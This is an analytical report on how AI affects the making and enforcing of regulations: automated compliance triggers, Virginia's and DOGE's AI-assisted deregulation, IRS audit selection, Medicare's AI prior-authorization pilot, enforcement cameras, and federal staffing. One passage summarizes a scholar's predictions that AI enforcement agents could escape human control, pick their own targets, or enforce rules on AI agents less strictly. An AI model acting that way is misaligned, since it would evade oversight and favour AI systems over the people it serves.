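Governments may also add rules that aren't worth adding. In Becker and Mulligan's model of political pressure, people resist a tax less when it wastes less. Similarly, if firms and taxpayers stop noticing the paperwork, they may stop resisting rules that bring no benefit. Their total compliance costs will fall only if the number of requirements grows by a smaller factor than the cost of each one falls.

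### Rules that wait for the software

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, applies the idea to rules for AI companies. Its two writers, who generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, expect AI agents to run safety tests, compile reports, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators. A legislature could therefore pass a rule now that takes effect only once software can do most of the work of complying. The writers call this condition an automatability trigger.

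Their sample law would fine anyone who exports certain AI models without authorization. It covers models that cost more than $10 million to train and could make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Human experts now do much of the testing for this danger, and large companies can afford that testing more easily than small ones. The law would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed. The test would have to be available to every firm for at most $10,000 per model, wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of harmless models, and miss no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones. All these numbers are placeholders.

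Even a 1 percent error rate can leave people with a lot to check. If 1,000 models take the test and five are dangerous, the test will flag those five and about ten harmless ones, so about two thirds of the flags will be wrong. The sample law does require a readable summary for human review.

A trigger would limit costs for small firms as well as large ones, and would give software companies reason to expect a market. Its main weakness is that models could become dangerous before anyone builds a good test for them, leaving the law passed but not in force. The paper acknowledges both this weakness and the difficulty officials would have in measuring compliance costs. Whoever certifies the software would in effect decide when the law comes into force, so firms that dislike the law would have a reason to dispute every certification.

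The paper also suggests rewarding firms that use approved software properly, for instance with fewer inspections or a presumption that they obeyed the law. That would save the regulator work too, but only if firms couldn't mislead the software by leaving things out.

### Costs that remain

Some compliance costs have little to do with paperwork. Dust controls, for example, made up most of the cost of the silica rule, and guarding a data center takes people and locks. If a law makes a company wait six months before releasing a model, AI cannot shorten the wait. When a law bans a profitable activity, the main cost is the lost profit, which easier paperwork doesn't reduce.

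*Automated Compliance* cites an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34 percent of its labor costs on regulatory tasks, which is the most it could save on labor by automating them all. The potential savings are larger in industries such as banking. Preventing financial crime costs an estimated $61 billion a year in the United States and Canada, and much of that work is checking customers and transactions on a screen.

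A regulation may also keep products off the market. The paper cites research finding that the European Union's data protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store, which cut the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third. AI might have helped developers who left because legal advice was too expensive, but it would not have helped those whose businesses depended on using data in ways the law forbids.

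The case for more rules, and more detailed ones, is therefore strongest for taxes, benefits and reporting duties, where paperwork is a large part of the cost of complying. Tax software has long made paperwork cheaper, so its history offers some evidence of the effects, though not from a controlled experiment.

### What tax software did to tax law

The share of American individual tax returns prepared by computer rose from 13 percent in 1987 to 67 percent for the 1997 tax year and 89 percent for 2006. Zelenak argued in *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era* (2010) that this removed a limit on Congress. When people did their taxes with a pencil, legislators avoided imposing long calculations on millions of taxpayers who would have complained, but software made those calculations painless.

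He points to two kinds of provision that spread over the same years. The alternative minimum tax makes people calculate their tax a second time, without some of the usual deductions, and pay the higher amount. An early version applied to 20,000 taxpayers in 1970, and the number reached 1.3 million in 2001 and 4.1 million in 2007. Phase-outs, which shrink a tax break as income rises, were rare before the 1980s. In 1997 alone, Congress created a child credit, two education credits, a deduction for student loan interest and two kinds of savings account, each with its own phase-out.

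Zelenak thinks software is the simplest explanation for the spread of these complicated tax provisions, but concedes that this is probably impossible to prove. The evidence is mixed. Congress passed several phase-outs in 1986, when few people used software. The minimum tax spread after 2001 mainly because Congress cut the regular tax without cutting the minimum tax to match. Some equally awkward calculations, such as deductions that apply only above a certain share of income, did not spread. Zelenak argues that they did not serve Congress's aims of raising tax rates quietly and limiting new benefits to people on low and middle incomes. Software probably removed an obstacle to complicated provisions, while Congress's political aims determined which ones passed.

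A writer at the Tax Policy Center once asked a staff member of the House tax committee why people would put up with an especially complex measure. "Turbo Tax," he replied with a smile. Like Zelenak, the writer suspected a link between tax software and complex tax law but doubted that anyone could prove it.

Lawmakers can also reverse complexity. A 2017 law reduced the number of people paying the minimum tax from about five million to about 200,000 within a year. But firms that sell compliance software have an interest in keeping the rules complex. IEEE Spectrum's *Software rules tax preparation but at what cost* makes this point about the maker of TurboTax, and an approved seller of AI compliance tools could have the same interest.

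Easier calculation has occasionally improved a rule. The US tax authorities used to let people work out interest on loans by an easy but inaccurate method. They stopped allowing it for most purposes in 1983, a year after an affordable financial calculator went on sale. Zelenak looked for good tax laws that software had newly made practical but found no convincing example.

His main objection to complex tax law is that people can't understand it. They can't judge whether the rules are fair, and they can't respond to an incentive they don't know about. Some people bought hybrid cars for a tax credit and discovered when they filed that the minimum tax had canceled it. A garden credit that people learn about only when their software claims it in April would not have persuaded them to plant a bush the previous spring. AI could improve on TurboTax by advising people before they act, but they would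 have to ask it and trust the answer.

### How Virginia cut a third of its requirements

AI can search for rules to remove as easily as it can write new ones. Virginia's Governor Glenn Youngkin took office in 2022 and told agencies to cut at least 25 percent of the requirements in their regulations. A requirement was anything a regulated person "must" or "shall" do or not do. He set up an Office of Regulatory Management to oversee the work. When he left in January 2026, the number of requirements had fallen 35.7 percent, from 335,511 to 215,727, according to the office's *End of Administration Report* (2026). Agencies had also cut about half the words from their guidance documents.

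Most of Virginia's regulatory reduction happened before AI was involved. Agencies had already reached a 26.8 percent reduction when the Governor announced an AI pilot in July 2025. The pilot can therefore account for at most a quarter of the final reduction, and probably less, because other work was already under way. The Pioneer Institute's *Using AI to Reduce State Regulations* credits the earlier cuts to several years of manual review.

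In *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform*, Bull describes the pilot, which he oversaw as the office's director. The software compared each regulation with the statute behind it and separated the requirements the statute required from those the agency had chosen to impose. It could also flag conflicts, such as a $200 fee where the statute allowed only $100. It then estimated costs and benefits, produced a "heat map" of rules that seemed to cost a lot and achieve little, and looked for less burdensome rules in other states. Officials decided what to change, and changes still had to go through the state's normal procedure.

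A rough cost-benefit estimate took about 20 seconds, and one that searched the web for studies took 15 to 20 minutes. Where the software found no source, it guessed and labeled the figure as a guess. These estimates may be good enough for choosing which rules to examine first, but they are weak grounds for repeal because the benefits of a safety rule are often harder to find online than its costs.

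Some cuts were minor and others substantial. Parents no longer have to get childcare forms notarized. Cosmetologists need 1,000 hours of training instead of 1,500, which the office counted as a one-third reduction in each related requirement. The office also gave partial credit for building code changes on matters such as insulation and stair heights, which took an estimated $24,102 off the cost of a new house. It divided this by the $93,870 that regulation is thought to add to the price and counted the result as a 25.7 percent reduction. Many building rules therefore still exist in a looser form.

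Two departments, housing and transportation, account for 77 percent of the total reduction, while the health department cut less than 1 percent. The Pioneer Institute reports that about 240,000 of the original requirements were in outside documents, such as industry standards, that regulations told people to follow. Agencies had stopped enforcing some of these documents, so removing those from the regulations didn't change what anyone did. The office's own estimate of the savings is $1.4 billion a year, of which $1.2 billion dates from the manual review.

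Youngkin's successor replaced his review process with a new order, the Governor of Virginia's *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (2026). Under the order, the budget department reviews proposed regulations for their economic and policy effects. Agencies must still review existing rules periodically.

San Francisco and a Stanford research group used AI to search 16 million words of city law for outdated or duplicate reporting duties. The search led to a 351-page ordinance that proposed to delete or merge 174 of them.

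### The plan to delete half of federal rules

The federal plan was much larger. A DOGE presentation obtained by the press in July 2025 called for using an AI tool to analyze about 200,000 regulations and eliminating half of them by January 2026. Agencies would drop the rules that no statute required. Thubron reports in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* that DOGE projected savings of $1.5 trillion and that the tool had already made legal errors. According to The Guardian's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations* (2025), DOGE said the tool had helped make decisions on 1,083 sections of rules at the Department of Housing and Urban Development.

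According to documents released later, HUD's version, SweetREX, was supposed to recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a guide for these reviewers, describes a spreadsheet with one section of a rule in each row. Reviewers typed in objections as they would explain them to a co-worker, and the model worked them into the draft.

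FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes instructions that made elimination "the default case". Employees had to justify in writing any rule they wanted to keep, and if they were too busy to reply, the deletion stood. Robodebt put a similar burden on benefit recipients. Making deletion the default is fast, but it tends to remove the rules that nobody has time to defend, which are not necessarily the useless ones.

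DOGE claimed that the tool would cut rulemaking time by at least 90 percent. It estimated that lawyers and policy staff needed about 36 hours to review more than 100,000 comments, and that the tool would reduce this to 2.4 hours. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the review often took weeks, even for rules the department was rushing. It is unclear whether HUD has repealed anything based on the tool's output, and HUD's public list of AI uses does not include the tool.

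Agencies fell far short of the target of removing 100,000 regulations. They published 2,198 final rules in 2025 after Trump took office, and each of those, even the routine ones, would have had to eliminate about 45 regulations to reach it. DOGE reportedly disbanded eight months early. The Regulatory Review points out that, under a Supreme Court precedent, an agency generally has to seek comment and give reasons when it repeals a rule, just as it did when it made the rule.

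The White House reported 129 deregulatory actions for every new regulation over the administration's first eight months, and 646 such actions in 2025. Analysts at George Washington University found that the White House had counted only significant rules as new regulations, but had counted withdrawn guidance, policy letters and repeals of rules no longer in effect as deregulation. Government Executive's *Experts say Trump inflated his deregulation numbers* (2026) reported that experts across the political spectrum agreed the administration had overstated its success. They also thought it had changed how agencies make and repeal rules, and the university's analysis suggested that the ten-for-one order may have slowed new regulation.

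Some of the clearest repeals needed no AI. Republicans in Congress overturned 22 Biden-era rules under a law that lets a simple majority cancel recent rules. Agencies are still working on other repeals, which add to the number of rules in progress. The federal agenda for 2026 lists 345 economically significant rules, up from 243 in the previous agenda. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting — or is it?* attributes the rise to deregulation that has to go through the ordinary rulemaking procedure.

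### What the counts show so far

Leahey publishes monthly figures on federal rules for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*:

| Published in the month | October 2024 | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rules | 275 | 99 | 234 |
| Proposed rules | 126 | 41 | 139 |
| Documents flagged significant | 41 | 12 | 22 |

October 2025 is a low baseline because the government was shut down for 43 days from October 1, and the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, ran at about a fifth of its usual volume. Compared with that month, final rules more than doubled and proposals more than tripled. Compared with October 2024, final rules were down 15 percent and significant documents down 46 percent, while proposals were up 10 percent. October 2024 is also an imperfect baseline, because agencies often hurry to finish rules near the end of a president's term.

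From June to October 2026, agencies published about 272 final rules a month, some of them repeals. At that rate, they would publish roughly 3,260 in a year, well above the 2025 total but almost the same as in 2024. The number of proposals stayed between 139 and 171 a month, with no clear trend.

A count of documents gives the same weight to a one-line safety zone and a thousand-page fuel standard, so Leahey also counts obligations. An obligation is a single duty in a rule's text, with an actor, a word such as "must" or "may not", and an action, as in "the operator must inspect the equipment". Software with fixed rules finds these sentences. In October 2026 it found 1,365 in final rules and 1,191 in proposals, for a total of 2,556.

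Adding the two numbers together would overstate how many duties are binding. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* compared 954 proposals with their final versions and found that only 32 percent of proposed duties survived in recognizable form. The true share is probably higher, because the matching software can miss duties that an agency kept but heavily reworded. The count also gives a duty to file a form the same weight as a duty to rebuild a factory, and it covers what agencies publish in a month rather than everything in force.

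Even so, counting obligations can reveal what other counts miss. In May 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a licensing rule for small reactors with 625 obligations, more than twice as many as any other rule that month. Leahey notes that the rule was not flagged as "significant".

If AI were producing a surge of new regulation, the surge should appear first in proposals, since a final rule commonly follows a year or more later. The number of proposals would rise if agencies were writing more rules. If they were instead writing more detailed rules, with many special cases, that number would stay flat while each proposal contained more obligations. A surge of repeals would produce more final rules but few new obligations. To link any of these changes to AI, researchers would want to see it begin in the agencies that adopted AI drafting earliest.

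The rise would also have to last, because one busy month means little. According to Leahey, proposals contained 2,663 obligations in September 2026, more than twice as many as in October. The figures for late 2026 show no sustained surge, but they come from an administration that wants fewer rules. They cannot show what an administration that wanted more rules would do with the same tools.

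## AI in finding violations and imposing penalties

Existing rules can burden people more even if agencies issue no new ones, because most rules have only ever been enforced against some of the people who break them. To enforce a rule against one more person, an agency has to detect a possible violation, select the case, prepare a file, decide on a penalty and collect it. AI lowers the cost of all five stages, but by very different amounts.

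| Stage | What AI makes cheap | What still takes people |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Reading images, tax returns, claims and messages | Entering premises, taking samples, questioning witnesses |
| Selecting | Ranking millions of cases by likely violation | Auditing a random sample to find what the ranking misses |
| Preparing | Summarizing records, calculating sums, drafting notices | Getting records from people who refuse, checking the draft |
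| Deciding | Uncontested cases under clear rules | Contested hearings, questions of intent |
| Collecting | Reminders, deductions from refunds and wages | Seizing property, arresting people, tracing those who hide |

Selecting cases with AI still requires people. A model trained on past audits has data only on the kinds of taxpayers auditors picked, so it can miss cheating that nobody has looked for. To correct for this, the IRS has long audited a random sample of returns, which requires the same trained staff as any other audit.

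Collection costs little when the state already controls the person's money. Pursuing someone who works for cash and ignores letters costs about as much as it did before AI. An agency that denies a claim before paying it has no money to recover.

### Tax audits and swimming pools

As of June 2025 the IRS had 126 active uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It left 65 of them off the public list because they were too sensitive or were exempt research. One use is choosing which returns to audit. A badly chosen audit takes up scarce staff and finds nothing. GAO reported in 2023 that more than 80 percent of IRS audits of large partnerships since 2010 had ended with no change to the return. In September 2023 the IRS announced that it was using AI to help choose 75 of the largest partnerships for audit.

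*The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined the AI models the IRS uses to select returns for audit. A high percentage of the audits that resulted from these models ended with no change, according to a summary on the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes. TIGTA wanted the IRS to feed the results of finished audits back into the models. The no-change rate is the closest thing to a published error rate for audit selection, but it is ambiguous because it includes both correct returns and returns the auditor could not figure out.

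The IRS closed about half a million audits in fiscal year 2024 and recommended some $29 billion in additional tax. It has not published a separate yield for audits that AI selected. The agency has lost nearly a third of its audit staff, according to Money (2026), and GAO found that staff cuts had left too few skilled people to support the AI tools or build new ones. Better audit selection can make up for some of the lost staff. If half of all audits found something, for example, that share would have to rise to about 71 percent for 30 percent fewer auditors to complete the same number of productive audits.

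France also used AI to find undeclared swimming pools. A typical pool adds about €200 a year to its owner's property tax, and many owners never declared theirs. In a trial that began in nine departments in 2021, software outlined pools in aerial photographs and compared them with tax records. By August 2022 the tax office had found 20,356 undeclared pools and expected to collect about €10 million from them, or roughly €490 a pool, which probably includes tax for earlier years.

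That spring, French newspapers had reported an error rate of about 30 percent, partly because the software mistook solar panels for pools. Tax officers checked the images, and owners could reply before they owed anything, so a mistake mostly wasted time. The task also suited automation unusually well because a pool is visible from the air, is taxable whatever its owner intended, and cannot be moved to avoid the bill. The tax office found it harder to tell a taxable home extension from a tent. It later expanded the program to the rest of mainland France.

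### Cameras on New York's buses

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority has put cameras on more than a thousand buses. Software from Hayden AI recognizes cars that block a bus lane and, since 2024, cars that are double-parked or standing at a bus stop. City staff are supposed to review each case before a notice goes to the car's owner. The fine starts at $50 and rises in steps to $250 for repeated violations within a year.

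The MTA's public file of camera records since October 2019 contains millions of entries. Many never led to a fine, because the vehicle was exempt or its owner could not be identified. In late 2024 the city and the MTA acknowledged about 3,800 mistaken tickets that reviewers had failed to catch, around 870 of them for cars parked legally. These mistakes are a small fraction of the total, but they came from a small part of the network, so they do not give an error rate for the whole program.

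The MTA measures the cameras' results mainly by bus speeds, which it says have risen by about 5 percent on average on routes with cameras. The cameras are meant to keep drivers out of bus lanes, and how well they do so depends on both the size of the fine and the chance of getting one.

### What happens to a fine when detection becomes cheap

Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A person who is thinking of breaking a rule compares the gain with the expected penalty,

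E = p × f,

where p is the probability that the state detects and penalizes the violation and f is the fine. Suppose stopping in a bus lane saves a delivery driver time worth $4, the fine is $100, and the city catches 1 percent of violations. The expected penalty is 0.01 × $100 = $1, so the driver stops there. Cameras then raise the probability to 10 percent while the fine stays at $100. The expected penalty becomes $10, and the driver finds somewhere else to park.

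The law's effect is now ten times as severe, although no legislature has voted to change it. A fine of $1 ÷ 0.10 = $10 would restore the old deterrent. The next table assumes a million violations a year at first, half of which stop when the expected penalty rises to $10.

| | Violations | Fines issued | Total fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% caught, $100 fine | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | $1 million |
| 10% caught, $100 fine | 500,000 | 50,000 | $5 million |
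| 10% caught, $10 fine | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | $1 million |

With the $10 fine, ten times as many drivers get a ticket as before, but deterrence and revenue stay the same. This is practical only if a ticket costs much less than $10 to issue, which used to be unlikely.

Becker's model also explains why fines are often large compared with the offense. Catching people costs the state money, while raising a fine costs it almost nothing, so the cheap way to deter offenses is to catch few people and fine them heavily. This reason for large fines weakens as detection gets cheaper. But the old deterrent may have been too weak. If inspectors reach a workplace once in many decades, the expected penalty for a dust violation is tiny, and raising it tenfold might bring it closer to what legislators wanted, though the formula doesn't determine the right level.

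It also treats the probability and severity of punishment as interchangeable. The philosopher Lazar (2024) makes the same assumption in *Automatic Authorities* when he argues that automating a penalty gives it more weight in a person's decisions, just as increasing it does. Many studies of crime find that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. If that holds for parking, the fine that restores the old deterrent is below $10. Drivers respond to how likely they think a fine is, so a camera that nobody knows about produces fines without deterring anyone.

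New York's rising scale of fines shows how cameras can change the effect of an old penalty design. When a traffic officer had to be present, only an unlucky or very persistent driver would have reached the $250 fine. A driver who makes the same delivery on a camera route every morning could reach it in a week or two, perhaps before the first notice arrives.

### Medicare's advance review

Traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, has rarely required doctors to ask permission before treating a patient. In January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began requiring this in six states for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain. The pilot may affect about 6.4 million people, according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026). A refusal to pay enforces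 Medicare's coverage rules by withholding money, and it comes earlier than a fine would.

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes an arrangement in which a private company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI, and a human clinician must review every denial. The company earns a share of the money Medicare saves, but loses the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Medicare reimburses its ordinary claims contractors for the cost of their reviews instead. Poor quality scores reduce the companies' pay by only 5 to 10 percent, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare.

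The number of denials is uncertain. EFF counts more than 20,000 by two companies in the first three months, while Terzo, who also draws on the roughly 1,000 pages released in the lawsuit, gives 5,944 for two vendors. The counts may cover different companies or different stages of a request. In a June 2026 letter, members of Congress were still asking CMS for each state's approval, denial and appeal rates (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

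Early figures from Texas are the best indication of errors. The program approved about 62 percent of requests at first, and 84 percent after a physician reviewed the rest, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians therefore reversed nearly three in five initial refusals. The final refusal rate was 16 percent, compared with 12 percent for standard requests to private Medicare plans in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, though those plans review a different mix of treatments.

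Human review does not guarantee a correct decision. A federal investigation published in 2022 found that 13 percent of the denials it examined at private Medicare plans were for requests that met Medicare's rules, according to Kiowa County Press' *Medicare’s new AI experiment sparks alarm among doctors, lawmakers*.

Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota used health records from 2024 to mid-2026 to compare the six states in Medicare's prior-authorization pilot with the rest of the country. Patients in the pilot states got 15 percent fewer steroid injections than expected, and use of the other targeted services fell by nearly 20 percent, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The difference was largest in the first three months and then narrowed.

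Nobody yet knows whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, as Hannah Neprash, who led the study, acknowledged. Doctors may have stopped ordering treatments that did little good, but some patients may also have been waiting for care or have given up on it. CMS's notice of the pilot in the Federal Register (2025) cites an evaluation of an earlier program that required approval for repeated ambulance rides. The evaluation found no harm to patients as measured by emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. Those measures are less suited to injections for back pain, because a patient can suffer for weeks without appearing in any of them.

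The process was slow even with faster software. Companies were supposed to answer within three days, but EFF found one request that had waited 83 days. In February CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. Authorizations that used to take one to three days took 15 to 20 at the University of Washington's four hospitals, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026). Hospitals in the state also reported adding staff to handle the paperwork. The companies largely blamed the rushed start, so later figures may be better. Still, requiring approval creates work for every doctor who requests it, unlike a fine, which falls mostly on people who broke a rule.

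### Immigration records

There is much less public evidence about immigration enforcement. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the software company Palantir a contract of about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help officers choose whom to pursue and track each case through to departure. Another Palantir tool, ELITE, maps possible targets. It shows a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current, 404 Media reported in January 2026.

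Some of the addresses come from health records. In July 2025 the government agreed to give ICE access to data on 79 million people in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. A group of states sued, and at the end of that year a federal judge let ICE use addresses and other basic details from those states but barred it from using their medical information. In April 2026 the National Health Law Program (2026), an advocacy group, sued to obtain the policies behind the sharing because the health department had released no records in response to its request.

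ICE has not published an error rate or a yield for ELITE. Neither can be calculated from arrest totals, because many leads come from jails and local police. The tools make it cheaper to find an address, but officers still have to go there, and a wrong address can send armed officers to a stranger's home. The government wanted many more arrests, and it hired people while it was buying software. The Department of Homeland Security announced in January 2026 that ICE had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000.

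SAVE, a related federal database for checking immigration status, allows a rough check of accuracy. In 2025 the federal government made it easier for states to compare whole voter rolls with SAVE, which is ordinary record matching and needs no AI. Texas checked more than 18 million registered voters and announced in October that it had found 2,724 "potential noncitizens". Counties wrote to them, and those who did not prove their citizenship within 30 days could lose their registration. In Travis County, which includes most of Austin, about a quarter of the people on the list had already shown proof of citizenship when they registered through the state's driver's license agency.

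### A small error rate in a large population

If the rest of Texas was like Travis County, the match wrongly flagged about 680 citizens out of 18 million voters, or fewer than four in every 100,000. Because real violations were so rare, even this low error rate would mean that at least a quarter of the people on the list had done nothing wrong.

The effect is stronger at the error rates AI systems usually have. Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to check all 10 million of its recipients, and 1 percent of them are cheating. The software flags 90 percent of the cheats and mistakenly flags 1 percent of the honest recipients.

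| | Cheating | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Flagged | 90,000 | 99,000 |

The agency has caught 90,000 people who were cheating and wrongly accused 99,000 who were not, so 52 percent of its accusations are false. If only one recipient in a thousand were cheating, the same software would catch 9,000 people and wrongly accuse 99,900, so 92 percent of the accusations would be false.

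Cheap checking makes this problem worse even when the software stays the same. Suppose the agency could previously afford to check only 20,000 high-risk cases, half of which involved cheating. The software would have caught 9,000 cheats and wrongly flagged 100 honest people, so about 1 percent of its accusations would have been false. Checking everyone catches ten times as many cheats but wrongly accuses nearly a thousand times as many honest people. Robodebt similarly went from checking a selected group to checking every discrepancy, with a worse test.

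To keep false accusations to one in twenty of all accusations, the software could flag only about one honest person in 2,100. The agency could also have people check each flag. Suppose reviewers clear 95 percent of the honest recipients and mistakenly clear 5 percent of the cheats. The agency would then rightly accuse 85,500 people and wrongly accuse 4,950, or 5.5 percent of those accused. At half an hour a case, the review would take about 94,500 hours, a year's work for around 50 people. This is a modest expense for an agency that pays 10 million people.

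Reviewers achieve such results only if they have evidence that the software lacked. Michigan's unemployment staff had no such evidence. The reviewers in Texas's Medicare program had medical training and could overrule the initial decision. An agency that relies on review therefore has to pay reviewers to do more than sign off on decisions, and it has to let them reject those decisions.

### Who chooses the targets

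An agency with more flagged cases than its staff can handle has to choose among them. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to make some of these choices, and eventually to decide for themselves which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. Officials are selective today partly because they cannot pursue every case. AI agents might work fast enough to remove that limit and penalize even the smallest violation. Kolt thinks this would probably be a change for the worse because it would make unjust laws harder to resist.

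He also worries about who would control the agents. A government could direct them at dissenters, and a company that supplies them could have them overlook violations that suit its business. If people lost control of the agents, they might enforce the law in ways nobody had chosen. An agent might also enforce rules that apply to AI agents less strictly. Many agencies would probably build on the same few models, so a bias in one model could affect tax, policing and benefits at once. These are predictions, and no current program leaves the choice of laws to an AI agent.

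However, agencies have already handed some of the choice to contractors. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the document launching the Medicare pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the participating companies. Patients under the same federal program could get different answers depending on which company had their state's contract. Ohio's company told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Washington's company denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF.

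Defenders of automatic enforcement answer that human discretion is often worse. An officer can let a friend go or stop a stranger because of his race, while a camera applies the same rule to every license plate. Treating like cases alike is one of Lazar's standards for legitimate power, and Kolt notes that AI could make law more consistent.

There is good evidence for this view from Chicago, where speed cameras came much closer than the police to treating drivers equally. In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (2024), Wenfei Xu and colleagues used phone location data to estimate who drove on each street. Where half of the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54 percent of speed-camera tickets but accounted for about 70 percent of police stops.

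Even if cameras treat passing drivers equally, where they are placed affects who gets ticketed. ProPublica found in 2022 that Chicago's cameras had ticketed households in mostly Black and Hispanic areas at about twice the rate of those in white areas, partly because of wider roads that invite speeding. This is compatible with the finding of equal treatment, which compared tickets with the drivers on a street, because ProPublica compared neighborhoods.

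The objective set for tax audit software can produce a bias that no official intended. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn et al., 2023) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although the IRS does not collect data on race. An important cause was the audits of people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers. In simulations of audits within that group, choosing the returns with the most unpaid tax did not lead to more audits of Black claimants, but choosing returns to minimize the number of audits that found nothing tended to do so.

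TIGTA also wanted better models to reduce the number of fruitless audits. That aim is reasonable, but pursuing it alone could widen the racial gap in audits, and pursuing the largest sums would mean more complicated audits for a smaller staff. Whoever sets an AI agent's objective is deciding whom to pursue, even if the agent selects every taxpayer.

The argument from even-handedness is therefore strongest when detection is nearly complete and the rule is simple, as with a car in a bus lane. It is weaker when an agency can act on only a few of the cases it finds, because a person or a program still has to rank them. Software makes the ranking easier to test, because an auditor can run the same tax return twice with one detail changed, which is impossible with an experienced examiner's hunch. Outsiders would need access to the model to do this, and tax agencies have a good reason to refuse,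 since a published ranking would show people how to avoid an audit. Inspectors like TIGTA, who can see the secret models, would therefore have to do the testing.

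## Fewer staff or more activity: how governments have used the savings

The IRS lost nearly a third of its audit staff while it was using AI to choose audits. If software had already taken over the auditors' work, the government kept the savings by employing fewer people. But if the auditors left before software could replace them, this was an ordinary budget cut with software added afterward. The order of events and the effect on the work help show which happened.

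### Who left the US government

GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) covers 22 large agencies. Between December 2024 and January 2026 their civilian staff fell from 2.27 million to 2.01 million, or by 11.3 percent, and every one of them shrank. These are some of the largest and smallest declines:

| Agency | December 2024 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 4,273 | 2,326 | −46% |
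| General Services Administration | 13,391 | 8,467 | −37% |
| Housing and Urban Development | 8,090 | 5,625 | −30% |
| Treasury (includes the IRS) | 117,063 | 86,461 | −26% |
| Labor (includes OSHA) | 14,504 | 11,155 | −23% |
| Social Security Administration | 57,952 | 49,988 | −14% |
| Transportation | 57,462 | 53,107 | −8% |
| Homeland Security | 231,337 | 229,342 | −1% |

The Defense Department lost the most employees, about 83,000. Just the News' *Federal workforce down 340,000 under Trump, nearing Clinton-era record, jobs data show* gives a larger total since January 2025, though its figures may cover more of the government.

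About 83 percent of the people who left retired or resigned, including roughly 129,000 who had accepted months of paid leave in return for quitting. Formal layoffs made up only 2 percent of departures. An agency that wanted software to take over particular tasks would have chosen which posts to close, but here most of the employees who left chose to go. The hiring freeze did reflect priorities, since it allowed exemptions for immigration enforcement, which helps explain why Homeland Security hardly shrank.

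The federal workforce shrank by 256,000 in 2025, but the deficit barely moved (Rowland, 2026). If each lost post had cost $150,000 a year with benefits, the saving would be about $38 billion, or roughly half a percent of federal spending. Most of the budget goes to benefit programs, health care, interest and defense.

### Fewer audits, more letters

The IRS had about 102,000 employees before the 2025 tax filing season and 74,000 a year later. According to TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026), a third of the revenue agents, who carry out audits, had left by January 2026. *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that TIGTA considers the remaining headcount "consistent with historical staffing" but notes that many experienced people left quickly.

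The number of IRS employees working on audits and collection fell by 28 percent between the end of fiscal year 2024 and the end of 2025, and the agency started 30 percent fewer audits of individuals, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. Revenue from audits fell by 35 percent. If AI made each auditor more productive, the effect was too small to show in these totals. The number of audits the IRS finished stayed near half a million, but many had begun before the staff cuts.

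The 27 percent fall is measured from 2024, a peak year paid for with temporary money. Audits of people with incomes above $400,000 rose from about 35,000 in 2023 to 58,000 in 2024, according to Taxgirl (2026). The fall leaves about 42,000, still more than in 2023.

Automatic letters, by contrast, increased. *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in fiscal year 2025 the IRS sent about 3.2 million notices to people who had not filed a return, after sending none in 2023. Over those two years, collection revenue rose by 17 percent. The letters needed no new technology, since the IRS had only paused them during the pandemic, but they show how an agency can contact more people while losing staff. Total enforcement revenue still fell by 5 percent in 2025, but Treasury officials told Reuters that it rose by 12 percent in the first five months of fiscal year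 2026. Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* explains that most of this money comes from unpaid balances, so it can rise while audits decline.

Record matching did not make up for the lost audits. According to the IRS's *Compliance presence*, the Automated Underreporter program closed 987,460 cases in fiscal year 2025, less than a quarter of its 2010 total.

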